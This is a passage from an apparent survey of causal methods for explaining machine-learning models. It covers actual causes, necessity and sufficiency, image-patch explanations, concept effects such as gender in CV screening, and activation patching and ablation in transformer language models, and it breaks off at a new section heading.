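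Suppose a second bank refuses anyone who has defaulted on a loan or earns less than 20. An applicant has defaulted and earns 15. A common test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. The bank would have refused him for either the default or the low income alone, so the test identifies neither as a cause, even though nothing else led to the refusal. This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes are present and each is enough by itself.

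Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that can deal with such cases. It concerns actual causes, which are the facts that brought about one particular outcome, as opposed to general tendencies such as "defaults lead to refusals". Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a revised version with three conditions. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if:

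1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly while we hold some other variables at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets condition 2.

The default alone meets condition 1, because both it and the refusal occurred. If we remove it, the bank still refuses because of the low income, even when we hold the income at its actual value. The default therefore fails condition 2, and so does the low income alone. If we change both, the bank approves the loan, so the pair meets condition 2. The pair also meets condition 3, because changing either one alone doesn't change the decision. The pair is therefore the actual cause, and by Halpern's convention each part of it also counts as a cause.

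An earlier version of the definition counts each condition as a cause by itself. When we test one condition, it lets us change another variable, as long as that change alone doesn't affect the outcome. We first raise the income to 20, and the bank still refuses because of the default. We then remove the default as well, and the bank approves, so the default is a cause. The same argument works for the income.

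Holding variables at their actual values matters when one condition can pre-empt another. Suppose the bank's program checks for defaults first and checks income only if it finds none. The income check never refused our applicant, because the program had already stopped. If we remove the default but hold fixed the fact that the income check did not refuse him, the bank approves. So the default is an actual cause by itself, and the low income is not part of one. Chockler and Halpern discuss a standard example with the same structure, in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's rock would have hit it.

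This program gives every applicant the same decision as one that always checks both conditions. No experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish them, yet they differ in what caused this refusal. A claim about the actual cause of a decision can therefore depend on component-level facts. (Overdetermination also occurs among the components of a network, which complicates experiments that disable them.)

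### Responsibility, necessity and sufficiency

The degree of responsibility measures how close a fact came to being decisive. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before changing this one altered the outcome. For the applicant with two grounds for refusal, k is 1, so each ground has a responsibility of 1/2. If there were three sufficient grounds, each would have a responsibility of 1/3.

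A useful comparison is a bank that refuses only people who meet both conditions. The table gives the results for the same applicant. The baseline for the Shapley values is someone who meets neither condition.

| | Refuse if either condition holds | Refuse only if both hold |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing one condition | None | Approval |
| Smallest set that guarantees refusal | Either condition | Both conditions |
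| Smallest change that leads to approval | Both conditions | Either condition |
| Responsibility of each condition | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each condition | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values are the same for both rules, so the applicant can't use them to tell whether fixing one problem would be enough. The degrees of responsibility differ between the rules, but they are not shares of anything, and under the second rule they add up to 2.

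The second and third rows of the table show that sufficiency and necessity are separate matters. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, measure both as probabilities. We first choose a collection of cases z, which they call the context. For a condition c and an output y,

- probability of sufficiency = P(f(z) = y | c holds), the share of cases with the condition that have the output;
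- probability of necessity = P(c holds | f(z) = y), the share of cases with the output that meet the condition.

Suppose 100 people apply to the bank that refuses on either ground. Ten have only a default, 30 have only a low income, 10 have both and 50 have neither. The bank refuses the 50 who meet at least one condition. Each condition has a sufficiency of 1. The necessity of a default is 20/50 = 0.4, and that of a low income is 40/50 = 0.8.

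Pearl had earlier defined an explicitly counterfactual probability of necessity. For default, it is the share of refused applicants with a default whom the bank would have approved without it. This share is 10 of 20, or 0.5, and the corresponding share for low income is 30 of 40, or 0.75. None of these figures applies to our applicant as an individual, because he is one of the 10 whom the bank would still have refused if only one ground had been removed.

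Whether the definitions Watson and colleagues use are causal also depends on how the context is built. In an earlier example, two inputs were always equal and the model's output was the first of them. Over the real data, the second input is perfectly necessary and sufficient for an output of 1, even though the model ignores it. If we build the context by setting the two inputs independently, its sufficiency falls to 1/2, the same as a coin toss. Watson and colleagues mean their framework to cover both kinds of context, so a reader has to find out which one an explanation used.

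Their algorithm, LENS, estimates the sufficiency of every candidate combination of features. It keeps the smallest combinations that pass a chosen threshold and reports how many of the cases with the output they cover together. Watson and colleagues compared its choices with the features that SHAP ranked highest, using data on credit applications and spam emails. The sets from LENS had higher sufficiency at every size from one to nine features. LENS had an advantage because it searches for sufficiency, but the result shows that the top few features on an attribution list may not be enough to produce the output. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) tests common explanation methods and likewise finds that many do not reliably identify sufficient or necessary features.

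In another of their tests, a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. The words "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for this mistake, and replacing any one of them with "plate" made the output negative. They chose "plate" because the network classified the usual placeholder for an unknown word as positive, so using the placeholder would have mixed its own effect with the effect of removing a word.

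### Explaining an image by a patch of pixels

LENS has to go through every combination of features, which isn't feasible for an image with thousands of pixels. Researchers working on images have instead combined the theory of actual causes with approximate search.

Chockler and Halpern define an explanation, relative to a set of situations, as roughly a minimal set of facts that guarantees the outcome in all of them. At least one of the facts must also be part of an actual cause wherever the facts and the outcome both occur. In their example, one vote is enough to win an election with three voters, so each vote for the winner is an explanation by itself. Mothilal and colleagues used a stricter definition in 2021, under which only all three votes together would count. Chockler and Halpern find this unreasonable, and point out that a photograph of a cat may likewise have several explanations,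 such as the ears and nose or the tail and hind paws.

The choice of situations matters most when one output is very common. If nearly all the brain scans given to a network show no tumour, almost any single pixel comes close to guaranteeing the output "no tumour", but nobody would accept that pixel as the reason. Chockler and Halpern recommend calculating the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring them to be very close to 1. A good explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites.

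Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, built a tool called ReX on this definition. The situations are versions of the image with some parts masked, meaning painted over in a fixed colour. The explanation is the smallest set of pixels that gets the original classification when ReX masks everything else. ReX approximates it as follows:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
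2. Mask every combination of rectangles and record how the network classifies each result.
3. Calculate each rectangle's responsibility from the number of others that ReX must mask before it becomes decisive.
4. Divide the rectangles with high responsibility into four again, and continue until the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or further division stops being informative.
5. Repeat from 20 random starting divisions and average the results into a map of the whole image.
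6. Start from a fully masked image and restore pixels in order of responsibility until the original classification returns.

For a photograph of a ladybird, the result was 0.03% of the image. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, that would be about 15 pixels.

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three networks. To make the sizes comparable, they applied step 6 to the pixel rankings from every tool. The table shows the average share of the image that each tool's explanations needed on a set of everyday photographs. Grad-CAM highlights regions using gradients at a late layer, LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the image, and KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values.

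| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX took about 6 seconds per image, against about 4 for Grad-CAM. ReX's own developers made these comparisons, and they judged the tools largely by the size of their explanations, which ReX is designed to minimise and integrated gradients isn't. Results were mixed on whether the pixels fell on the object that people had outlined. With ResNet50, 64% of ReX's pixels fell on the object in one dataset, twice the share for Grad-CAM, but in another Grad-CAM and LIME did slightly better than ReX.

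### What a sufficient patch shows

A patch from ReX supports the claim that the network gives the patch, with all other pixels masked, the same class as the full image. Anyone with access to the network can check this. It doesn't follow that the network recognised the ladybird *because of* the 15 pixels in its patch.

The patch may not be necessary. In a photograph of a starfish, Chockler and colleagues found four separate patches that were each sufficient. This is another case of overdetermination, so masking one patch could leave the classification unchanged. They use this to criticise deletion, a standard quality measure that removes pixels in order of importance and gives an explanation a better score the faster the network's confidence falls. If an image contains several sufficient patches, confidence should fall slowly even when the explanation is good.

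The masking also creates an unusual input, a few pixels on a blank background. Chockler and colleagues defend masking on the grounds that covering a cat's ear doesn't alter the pixels of its eye, just as a person who walks in front of a camera leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. This shows that masking is a legitimate intervention on the pixels, but not that a network responds to the masked image as it would to a photograph. A network has to return some class even for a blank image, and if that class were "ladybird", the network would need none of the original pixels to return it. A different masking colour might also produce a different patch.

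A patch that is sufficient on a blank background may also stop being sufficient when more of the picture is visible. The general definition requires the classification to hold under every partial masking of the rest, whereas step 6 tests only the case where everything else is hidden. Chockler and colleagues treat the two requirements as equivalent, which seems to assume that restoring pixels never counts against a class. In their own measurements, though, ResNet50's average confidence as pixels were restored in ReX's order was higher than its confidence in the complete image on all four datasets. Some pixels in the full photographs must therefore have lowered its confidence.

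### The cost of an exact search

Approximation is hard to avoid here. Identifying actual causes is NP-complete, so in the worst case the running time of every known method grows faster than any polynomial in the number of variables. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 2^50,176 possible maskings, a number with more than 15,000 digits. The number of times ReX runs the network grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, but the patch it returns may not be the smallest. It also assumes that important pixels lie inside important rectangles, which Chockler and colleagues found to hold in practice but can't guarantee.

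*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) addresses the more general problem of finding all the actual causes of an outcome, including in models with random behaviour or variables that take more than two values. The basic algorithm changes one variable at a time, keeps a fixed number of the most promising combinations of changes, and extends those. Keeping more combinations finds more of the causes but takes longer. When the causal graph is available, a second algorithm starts with the outcome's direct causes and works backwards. For random models, a third algorithm reruns only the combinations whose effect is still uncertain, which saved up to 37% of the runs.

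Reyd and colleagues tested these algorithms on small artificial systems, not image classifiers. In a model of ten attackers trying to steal a computer's master key, which has a little over 100 variables, working backwards found every cause in about 1.2 seconds and 60,000 runs. However, the method depends on having the right graph. On 300 random models with five to ten variables, it found exactly the right causes every time when the graph was correct. When they deleted up to one true parent of each variable from the graph, it found exactly the right causes for only 40% of the models. Adding false parents only slowed the search.

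## Attributing a decision to a concept such as gender

A heat map marks the important pixels, but the reader has to work out what they mean. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) applied Grad-CAM to a network that classifies photographs of faces as young or old. The heat maps highlighted one man's chin and the area around one woman's eyes. They didn't show whether wrinkles, make-up or lighting mattered there, or what change would have made the network classify either person as old.

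Several words in a CV can indicate the applicant's gender, such as a first name, a pronoun or "chairwoman" in the title of a former post. Changing only one of them makes the CV inconsistent. Someone who asks whether gender affected a decision is asking about the concept that all these words express, rather than about any one word.

A concept-based explanation therefore makes its claim about a variable that people can name, such as gender or work experience, even though the model has no separate input for it. The usual estimand is the causal concept effect, which Yash Goyal and colleagues defined in 2019. It is the expected change in the output when an intervention changes the concept C from c to c′:

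CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where X is the text or image and f(X) is the model's output. An individual version asks the same about one case, with its other circumstances held fixed. Because the model only receives X, the intervention needs a rule for how a change in the concept changes the text. Two reasonable rules can give very different answers.

### Direct and total effect

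In this invented example, a company uses a model to screen CVs. The model accepts 80% of CVs without a career gap and 40% of those with one. Half of the women's CVs have a gap, compared with 10% of the men's. The acceptance rates are

- women: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%
- men: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 80% = 76%

One auditor takes the women's CVs and swaps only the gender markers, such as names and pronouns. The model still accepts 60%, so the direct effect of gender, with career gaps held fixed, is zero. A second auditor also lets the change in gender affect career gaps, so that only 10% of the altered CVs have one. Acceptance rises to 76%, so the total effect, which includes everything that follows from the change in gender, is 16 percentage points. All of it passes through career gaps, which are a mediator, meaning a variable through which one thing affects another.

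Both auditors are right. "Gender made no difference" is true of the markers and false if gender's influence on careers counts, so a claim about gender has to specify the intervention. (Whether the 16 points amount to indirect discrimination is a legal question, which a later section takes up.)

Rerunning the model is enough to check the direct effect, but the total effect, like a causal Shapley value, also depends on an assumed causal structure. The 16-point figure depends on the assumption that gender and career gaps have no common cause.

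Suppose the company finds some applicants through a return-to-work scheme that advertises mainly to women. Everyone from the scheme has a gap, and nobody else does. Half of the women and a tenth of the men came through it. The company's records would look the same, but the recruitment channel influences both who applies and whether they have a gap. Changing an applicant's gender without changing the channel would leave the gap as it was, and the total effect would be zero.

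Even without a common cause, the average effect isn't enough to determine whether a particular woman has a gap because of her gender. Suppose 50 of 100 women have a gap, and 10 of the 100 would have one if they were men. If those 10 are all among the 50, then 40 of the 50 have a gap because of their gender. If none of them are, all 50 do. The share of gaps caused by gender is therefore between 80% and 100%, and narrowing that range requires further assumptions about how gaps arise.

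### Concept activation vectors

Another approach is to look for the concept inside the network. The best-known method is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018:

1. Collect examples with and without the concept, and record the network's activations at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. Its coefficients form the concept activation vector, a direction in which the concept appears to increase.
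3. For each test input, calculate whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the output for a chosen class.
4. Report the share of inputs for which it would.

The third step measures a real effect of changing the activations. But the direction comes from association, so it may not isolate the concept. In the CV example, a classifier trained to separate women's CVs from men's could rely partly on career gaps. A step in its direction would then mix gender markers and gaps in unknown proportions, so the measured effect would be neither the direct effect nor the total effect. The score also ignores the size of the change, so a tiny increase on every input gives the maximum score of 1.

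Bjøru and colleagues compared TCAV with interventions on images. Their framework combines the network to be explained, a causal model of the concepts, and a generator that redraws an image with new concept values. They tested it on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as glasses. One network classified faces as attractive or not. For young people it had classified as unattractive, they estimated how often changing a concept would be sufficient to reverse the classification.

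| Change | TCAV score, women | Reversed, women | TCAV score, men | Reversed, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.995 | 3.4% | 0.977 | 0.3% |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.011 | 8.5% | 0.011 | 21.4% |
| Remove a big nose | 0.745 | 57.4% | 0.714 | 14.7% |

Some of the disagreement is expected, because a small step can raise the output on nearly every image while a full change pushes few of them over the threshold. But that doesn't explain the result for men with arched eyebrows. According to TCAV, removing the arched eyebrows should almost never help, yet it reversed about a fifth of the classifications. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that concepts correlated with arched eyebrows influenced the TCAV direction.

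The framework can also separate direct from total effects. In its causal model, make-up affects whether a nose looks pointed and eyebrows look arched. Among young women without make-up whom the network had classified as unattractive, adding make-up alone reversed 35.3% of the classifications. Letting the make-up also change the nose and eyebrows raised this to 41.0%. The second figure depends on equations that the data don't fully determine, but every set of equations compatible with the data and the causal graph gave a result between 40.1% and 44.2%.

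That range does not allow for mistakes in the graph itself. An algorithm proposed the graph from the data, and a language model decided the direction of the arrows. One arrow runs from gender to smiling, which Bjøru and colleagues concede may reflect how the photographs were selected. In an earlier paper, *CHIME* (2022), Biswas, Corti and colleagues asked crowdworkers to name the concepts in highlighted parts of images, then used an algorithm to infer a graph from the data. They note that such algorithms may not find a unique graph and may leave the direction of some arrows open.

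### LIBERTy, a benchmark with known effects

Nobody knows the true total effect of gender in a set of real CVs, which makes it hard to check an explanation of this kind. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid the problem by generating the texts from structural causal models that they wrote themselves:

1. The causal model draws a value for each concept from its causes and a random term.
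2. The program picks a persona, with details such as hobbies or motivations, and a template for the structure of the text.
3. The language model GPT-4o writes the text from these materials, with its random choice of words switched off.
4. To create a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, recalculates the concepts it affects, and has GPT-4o write the text again. The random terms, persona and template stay the same.

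The reference effect is the difference between a model's outputs on the two texts. It is a total effect, because the change spreads to other concepts. In the CV data, for instance, gender affects an applicant's quality only through education. Before rounding, being a man adds 0.4 to an education score that runs from 0 to 3.

| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Pairs of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
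| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with human resources | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | A post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | A personal statement | One of three levels of quality | 998 |

Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on the tasks, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. They scored the explanations on error distance and order-faithfulness. Error distance measures how far the estimated effects are from the reference effects, and 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness measures how often an explanation ranks the effects of two concept changes correctly. A perfect score is 1, and random ordering would get about 0.5. For example, if education raises the probability of a recommendation by 0.3 and gender raises it by 0.1, an explanation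 with scores of 5 for education and 2 for gender has the right order, even though the scores are in different units.

Five of the eight methods use matching. They look for existing texts that have the new concept value and otherwise resemble the original, then compare the model's outputs.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by activations of a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
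| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by activations of a network not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Having a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (disease data and three models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

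The eighth method, ConceptShap, uses Shapley values to divide credit among TCAV directions, and it ranks concepts only over a whole dataset. When Toker and colleagues ran it on the three models they had trained, its order-faithfulness was 0.44, 0.33 and 0.45 on the three datasets, worse than random ordering. The best of the matching methods averaged 0.92, 0.86 and 0.85 for the same models.

That matching method may have had an advantage because it measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained on the same task. It explained DeBERTa's decisions much better than GPT-4o's (0.88 against 0.70 for individual texts), so it probably works best when the model being explained resembles the network that does the matching.

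### What LIBERTy adds to human-written counterfactuals

The main earlier benchmark, CEBaB (2022), used short restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one concept. Having a language model edit the text was the best explanation method on CEBaB, but it did no better than random ordering on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models both tend to make the smallest edit that changes the concept, and that CEBaB therefore rewarded methods for imitating human editors. LIBERTy's reference effects instead follow from stated equations. Its texts are also longer, and each of its causal graphs has at least eight concepts, while CEBaB has four.

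This is a real improvement for measuring total effects, but it doesn't show that small edits are useless. A small edit comes closer to measuring a direct effect. At the invented company, swapping the gender markers correctly gives a direct effect of zero, and it would fail only as an estimate of the 16-point total effect. The language model that edited the LIBERTy texts, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had permission to change the concepts that depend on the target, but it didn't have the equations that determine how much they should change. (Toker and colleagues describe the prompt they gave it as the best of four, although their own results put another slightly ahead, with an order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54.)

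The choice of effect also matters for their suggestion that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 responded only weakly to demographic concepts because the developers had tried to reduce bias. On the CV data, changing gender moved GPT-4o's output by 0.208 on their scale, compared with a true effect of 0.369. But gender acts only through education in these data, and GPT-4o's response to education was also about half the true effect (0.679 against 1.357). That would weaken its response to gender even if nobody had trained it to ignore gender. On the workplace violence data, GPT-4o was the most sensitive to race of all five models. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

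### Whether an edit changes only the intended concept

Toker and colleagues call their individual reference effects exact. They are exact for the procedure as a whole, including GPT-4o's writing habits, but the rewritten text may contain more than the intended change. In one of their published examples, the only concept changed is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new CV also includes claims that she has led teams and has a "proven track record". If a screening model ranked the new CV higher, those claims could be the reason.

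Thirteen annotators checked samples of the texts. They found 94.2% of the intended concept values overall, but only 84.7% in the CVs. They were mainly checking for missing information, so they might not have caught an added claim about leadership.

Generated images have the same problem. Bjøru and colleagues found that adding grey hair changed the classification to old for 31.8% of the faces previously classified as young. But the grey-haired images were visibly worse than the others, which the researchers acknowledge may have contributed. Their generator also treats age as either young or old. When it redraws someone near the boundary to change another feature, it may also make the person look younger, and the explanation would then attribute the change in classification to the wrong concept.

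One useful control is to have the generator redraw an image without changing any concept. If the network's output still changes, the redrawing itself affects the output. For text, one can label all the listed concepts before and after the edit, although this would miss unlisted concepts.

Imperfect edits may still be good enough to rank concepts. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) prove in *TimeSAE* that approximate counterfactuals preserve the order of two concept effects if the errors are small enough relative to the gap between the effects. If the true effects are 16 and 10 points, errors of less than 3 points in each estimate can't reverse their order. If they are 16 and 15, each error has to be below half a point to guarantee this. The theorem doesn't establish that any particular editor is this accurate.

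### Training a network to use its concepts

Researchers can also build the concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then calculates its output from those predictions. But even when the predictions are accurate, the output can depend on the wrong concepts. For example, a network might correctly predict that a bird has red plumage but classify the bird by its crest.

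Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, try to prevent this with a design called CCW-Net. It takes the last internal layer of an existing network and turns it into one vector for each concept. A new final stage calculates the output from these vectors alone. Training pushes the vector of an absent concept towards zero, so that it contributes little. Additional training objectives require that:

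- replacing the vector of an absent concept with one for a present concept doesn't change the output;
- the separate contributions of the present concepts add up to the correct output;
- the contributions of all the concepts add up to the total effect;
- each present concept contributes at least an equal share (this one is optional).

They then changed the concept vectors and measured how much of the resulting change in output came from concepts labelled as present. The earlier method in the table is CW-Net, a similar wrapper, for the first two tasks and a concept bottleneck model for the third.

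| Task | CCW-Net | Same design without the additional objectives | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving a simulated car | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Identifying bird species | Not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the design, and on the driving task the confidence intervals with and without the additional objectives overlap. CCW-Net's error in imitating the driving controls was also much larger than CW-Net's (0.0419 against 0.0015), though Rountree and colleagues report that both could complete the track. The bird test works by switching concepts off, which favours CCW-Net because its vectors for absent concepts are already close to zero.

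How accurately a network predicted concepts was a poor guide to these results. On the aircraft task, CW-Net predicted its two groups of concepts with 91.2% and 98.2% accuracy, yet its present concepts carried no more of the effect than they would if all four concepts shared it equally. In a separate experiment with CCW-Net, introducing errors into 10% of the concept labels reduced the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy hardly changed.

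The first training objective trains the network not to respond when someone switches on an absent concept. This keeps irrelevant concepts out of the explanation, but it also seems to make the explanation unreliable for judging what the network would have done if the concept had been present.

Rountree and colleagues state that their causal claims concern the concept vectors inside the wrapper, not the effect of the input on the output. Someone who built a CV-screening model this way could establish that its "gender" vector influenced the decision, but would still have to find out whether that vector responded to the applicant's gender markers, her career gap or both.

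## Changing internal parts of the network

Researchers test a claim about the parts of an ordinary network by overwriting an activation partway through a run and comparing the output with a normal run's. An ablation sets the activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, while activation patching replaces it with its value from a run on a different input.

Most of these experiments use transformer language models. A transformer splits its prompt into short pieces called tokens and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Each layer adds to these vectors through attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and small networks called MLPs, which work on each token separately. The model uses the final vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

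### A patching experiment step by step

The following example uses the prompts from *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that introduces these methods to non-experts, with invented numbers.

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. It answers "Paris", and the logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome is 3.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It answers "Rome", and the same difference is −2.
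3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the saved value. Suppose the difference is now 2.
4. Express the change as a share of the gap between the two normal runs. This is the normalised effect:

(patched − unpatched) / (source − unpatched) = (2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.8.

5. Repeat for other layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

The result shows that, on this pair of prompts, giving this activation its Eiffel Tower value moved the logit difference 80% of the way from the Colosseum run to the Eiffel Tower run. It doesn't show that the information has no other route to the output, or that the model usually relies on this one. It also doesn't show where the information originated, because an activation in a late layer may only pass on what earlier layers computed. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes activation patching as a way to find where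 information takes effect during a run, such as at a bottleneck.

The second prompt determines the comparison in the claim. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces information about the landmark, while swapping the English sentence for an Italian one traces information about the language. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't reveal components that recognise political leaders in general, because those components do the same thing in both runs.

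The choice of output measure also matters. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences. But a patch that simply damaged the model, making the Paris and Rome logits equal, would move the logit difference in our example from −2 to 0. That is a normalised effect of 0.4, even though the patch carried no information about Paris. Checking the two logits separately would help expose such damage.

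Since a transformer's layers add to a running total, one can calculate how much each component added to the final score without intervening on the network. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared these contributions with patching effects in two reward models, which are networks that score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. The average rank correlation was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, so a component's contribution did not predict the effect of replacing it.

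### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The experiment above put an activation from the run with the behaviour of interest into a run without it. Researchers call this denoising, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising does the reverse and tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give conflicting results, using a hypothetical component C that depends on two others, A and B.

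| Patch on A alone | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | No effect | Restores the behaviour |
| Noising | Breaks the behaviour | No effect |

A researcher who runs only one kind of patch will therefore miss A and B in one of the two circuits. The right-hand column is another case of overdetermination, this time inside the network.

### Components that take over after an ablation

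GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. A few of these, called name mover heads, supply the name. When the researchers ablated them, other heads began supplying the name.

Ablation makes important components look unimportant when later components compensate for the loss. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the *Hydra Effect* study found that later components made up for about 70% of an ablated component's contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 3 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.9.

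In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) points out that the backup heads are even easier to miss. They have little effect until someone has ablated the main heads, so a search that tests one component at a time misses them. So does any search that keeps only parts with a clear individual effect. For example, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) cut or weakened connections in image classifiers and kept the nodes where this had a statistically significant effect on the output. They found nearly the same nodes whichever intervention they used. This agreement is good evidence that the effects are real, but the method would miss a node whose loss another node makes up for.

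Backup is a case of pre-emption, like the bank program that stops at a default and never gets to the income check. Mueller also considers overdetermination, where two components act at once and neither pre-empts the other. Suppose a later neuron's value is min(a + b, 1), and a and b are both 1. Removing either leaves the value at 1. Mueller concedes that nobody has yet demonstrated this in a large language model, where several causes of one effect usually add up, so that each has a measurable effect. But he argues that researchers shouldn't accept missed causes as a small loss of coverage. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the omissions will follow a pattern and distort the overall account of how the network works.

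The surest remedy is to ablate components in groups, but 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs, and there are far too many larger groups to test. Mueller suggests steps that need less computation. Researchers can ablate the components they have already found and search again, which is how the backup heads were discovered. They can also combine ablation with its opposite, forcing a component to be active on inputs where it normally isn't.

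Researchers can also use group ablations to correct the labels they give to components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) re-examined four heads that Wang and colleagues had classed as backups resembling the name movers. Three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so they don't seem to be backups. Another head from the backup group had a larger effect when the name movers were removed, rising from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup.

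### How a component's effect depends on the others

Backup is one example of an interaction, which means that the effect of changing one component depends on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that every noising experiment includes such interactions in its result. They define

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect.

Noising and denoising both change the component between the same two values, but the rest of the network processes the clean prompt during noising and the altered prompt during denoising.

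For one name mover head, the denoising effect on the logit difference was 2.575 and the noising effect was 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. This head ranks first of 144 by denoising but twelfth by noising. In contrast, nine heads that help to detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them does by denoising. The altered prompts contained no repeated name, so when one of these heads was restored alone, there was nothing for it to help detect.

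The size of the interaction has an upper limit:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in what bypasses it) × (maximum curvature of the remaining computation).

The size of the interaction can depend on how far the values on the altered prompt are from those on the clean prompt. Suppose the output is m × b, where m comes from the component and b from everything else, and both are 1 on the clean prompt. If both are 0 on the altered prompt, denoising m has an effect of 1 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0 and noising it has an effect of 1 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 1, so the interaction is 1. If both are 0.9 on the altered prompt, the effects are 0.09 and 0.1, and the interaction is only 0.01. If the output were m + b, which has no curvature, there would be no interaction at any distance.

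The gap also grew in real models as the prompts became less alike. When the prompts differed by a single word, which changed the subject from singular to plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). When all the names differed in the "John and Mary" task, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

Using very similar prompts is therefore one remedy, but it can hide some components. If the two prompts only swap the names, both contain a repeated name, and heads that detect the repetition no longer stand out. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend treating the interaction as a finding in its own right. A large value is a sign that the component's importance depends on the prompts.

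Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The 118 heads outside the circuit helped the model when the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit was ablated.

### Why effects don't add up to a chain

A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. Mueller shows this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because she ducked. But she would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so her survival doesn't depend on the boulder.

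One component of a network can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first changing the output overall. Suppose A raises B by 1, and B raises the output by 1, but A also lowers the output by 1 along another path. The two effects cancel, so changing A leaves the output as it was. Mueller expects such cases to be common, because many paths usually connect two components. It is safer to infer that A affects the output from the links between A and B and between B and the output when B is a bottleneck, meaning that A can affect the output only through B.

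Researchers who draw circuits as diagrams risk either leaving out important parts or including too many. If they require each part to affect the final output, they lose the parts that explain how an intermediate result came about. An earlier study of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, found an internal feature that promotes the next number in a list, but its diagram showed nothing leading into that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis with the activation of this feature as the outcome. He found features that detect particular numbers, then features that detect lists of numbers, then features that detect increasing sequences. If researchers instead keep every local link, the diagram soon becomes too large to understand and includes details specific to the test prompts, such as the citation detector in Mueller's diagram. He recommends testing on varied data and reading each arrow as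 a claim only about the two parts it joins.

### Patching along a single direction

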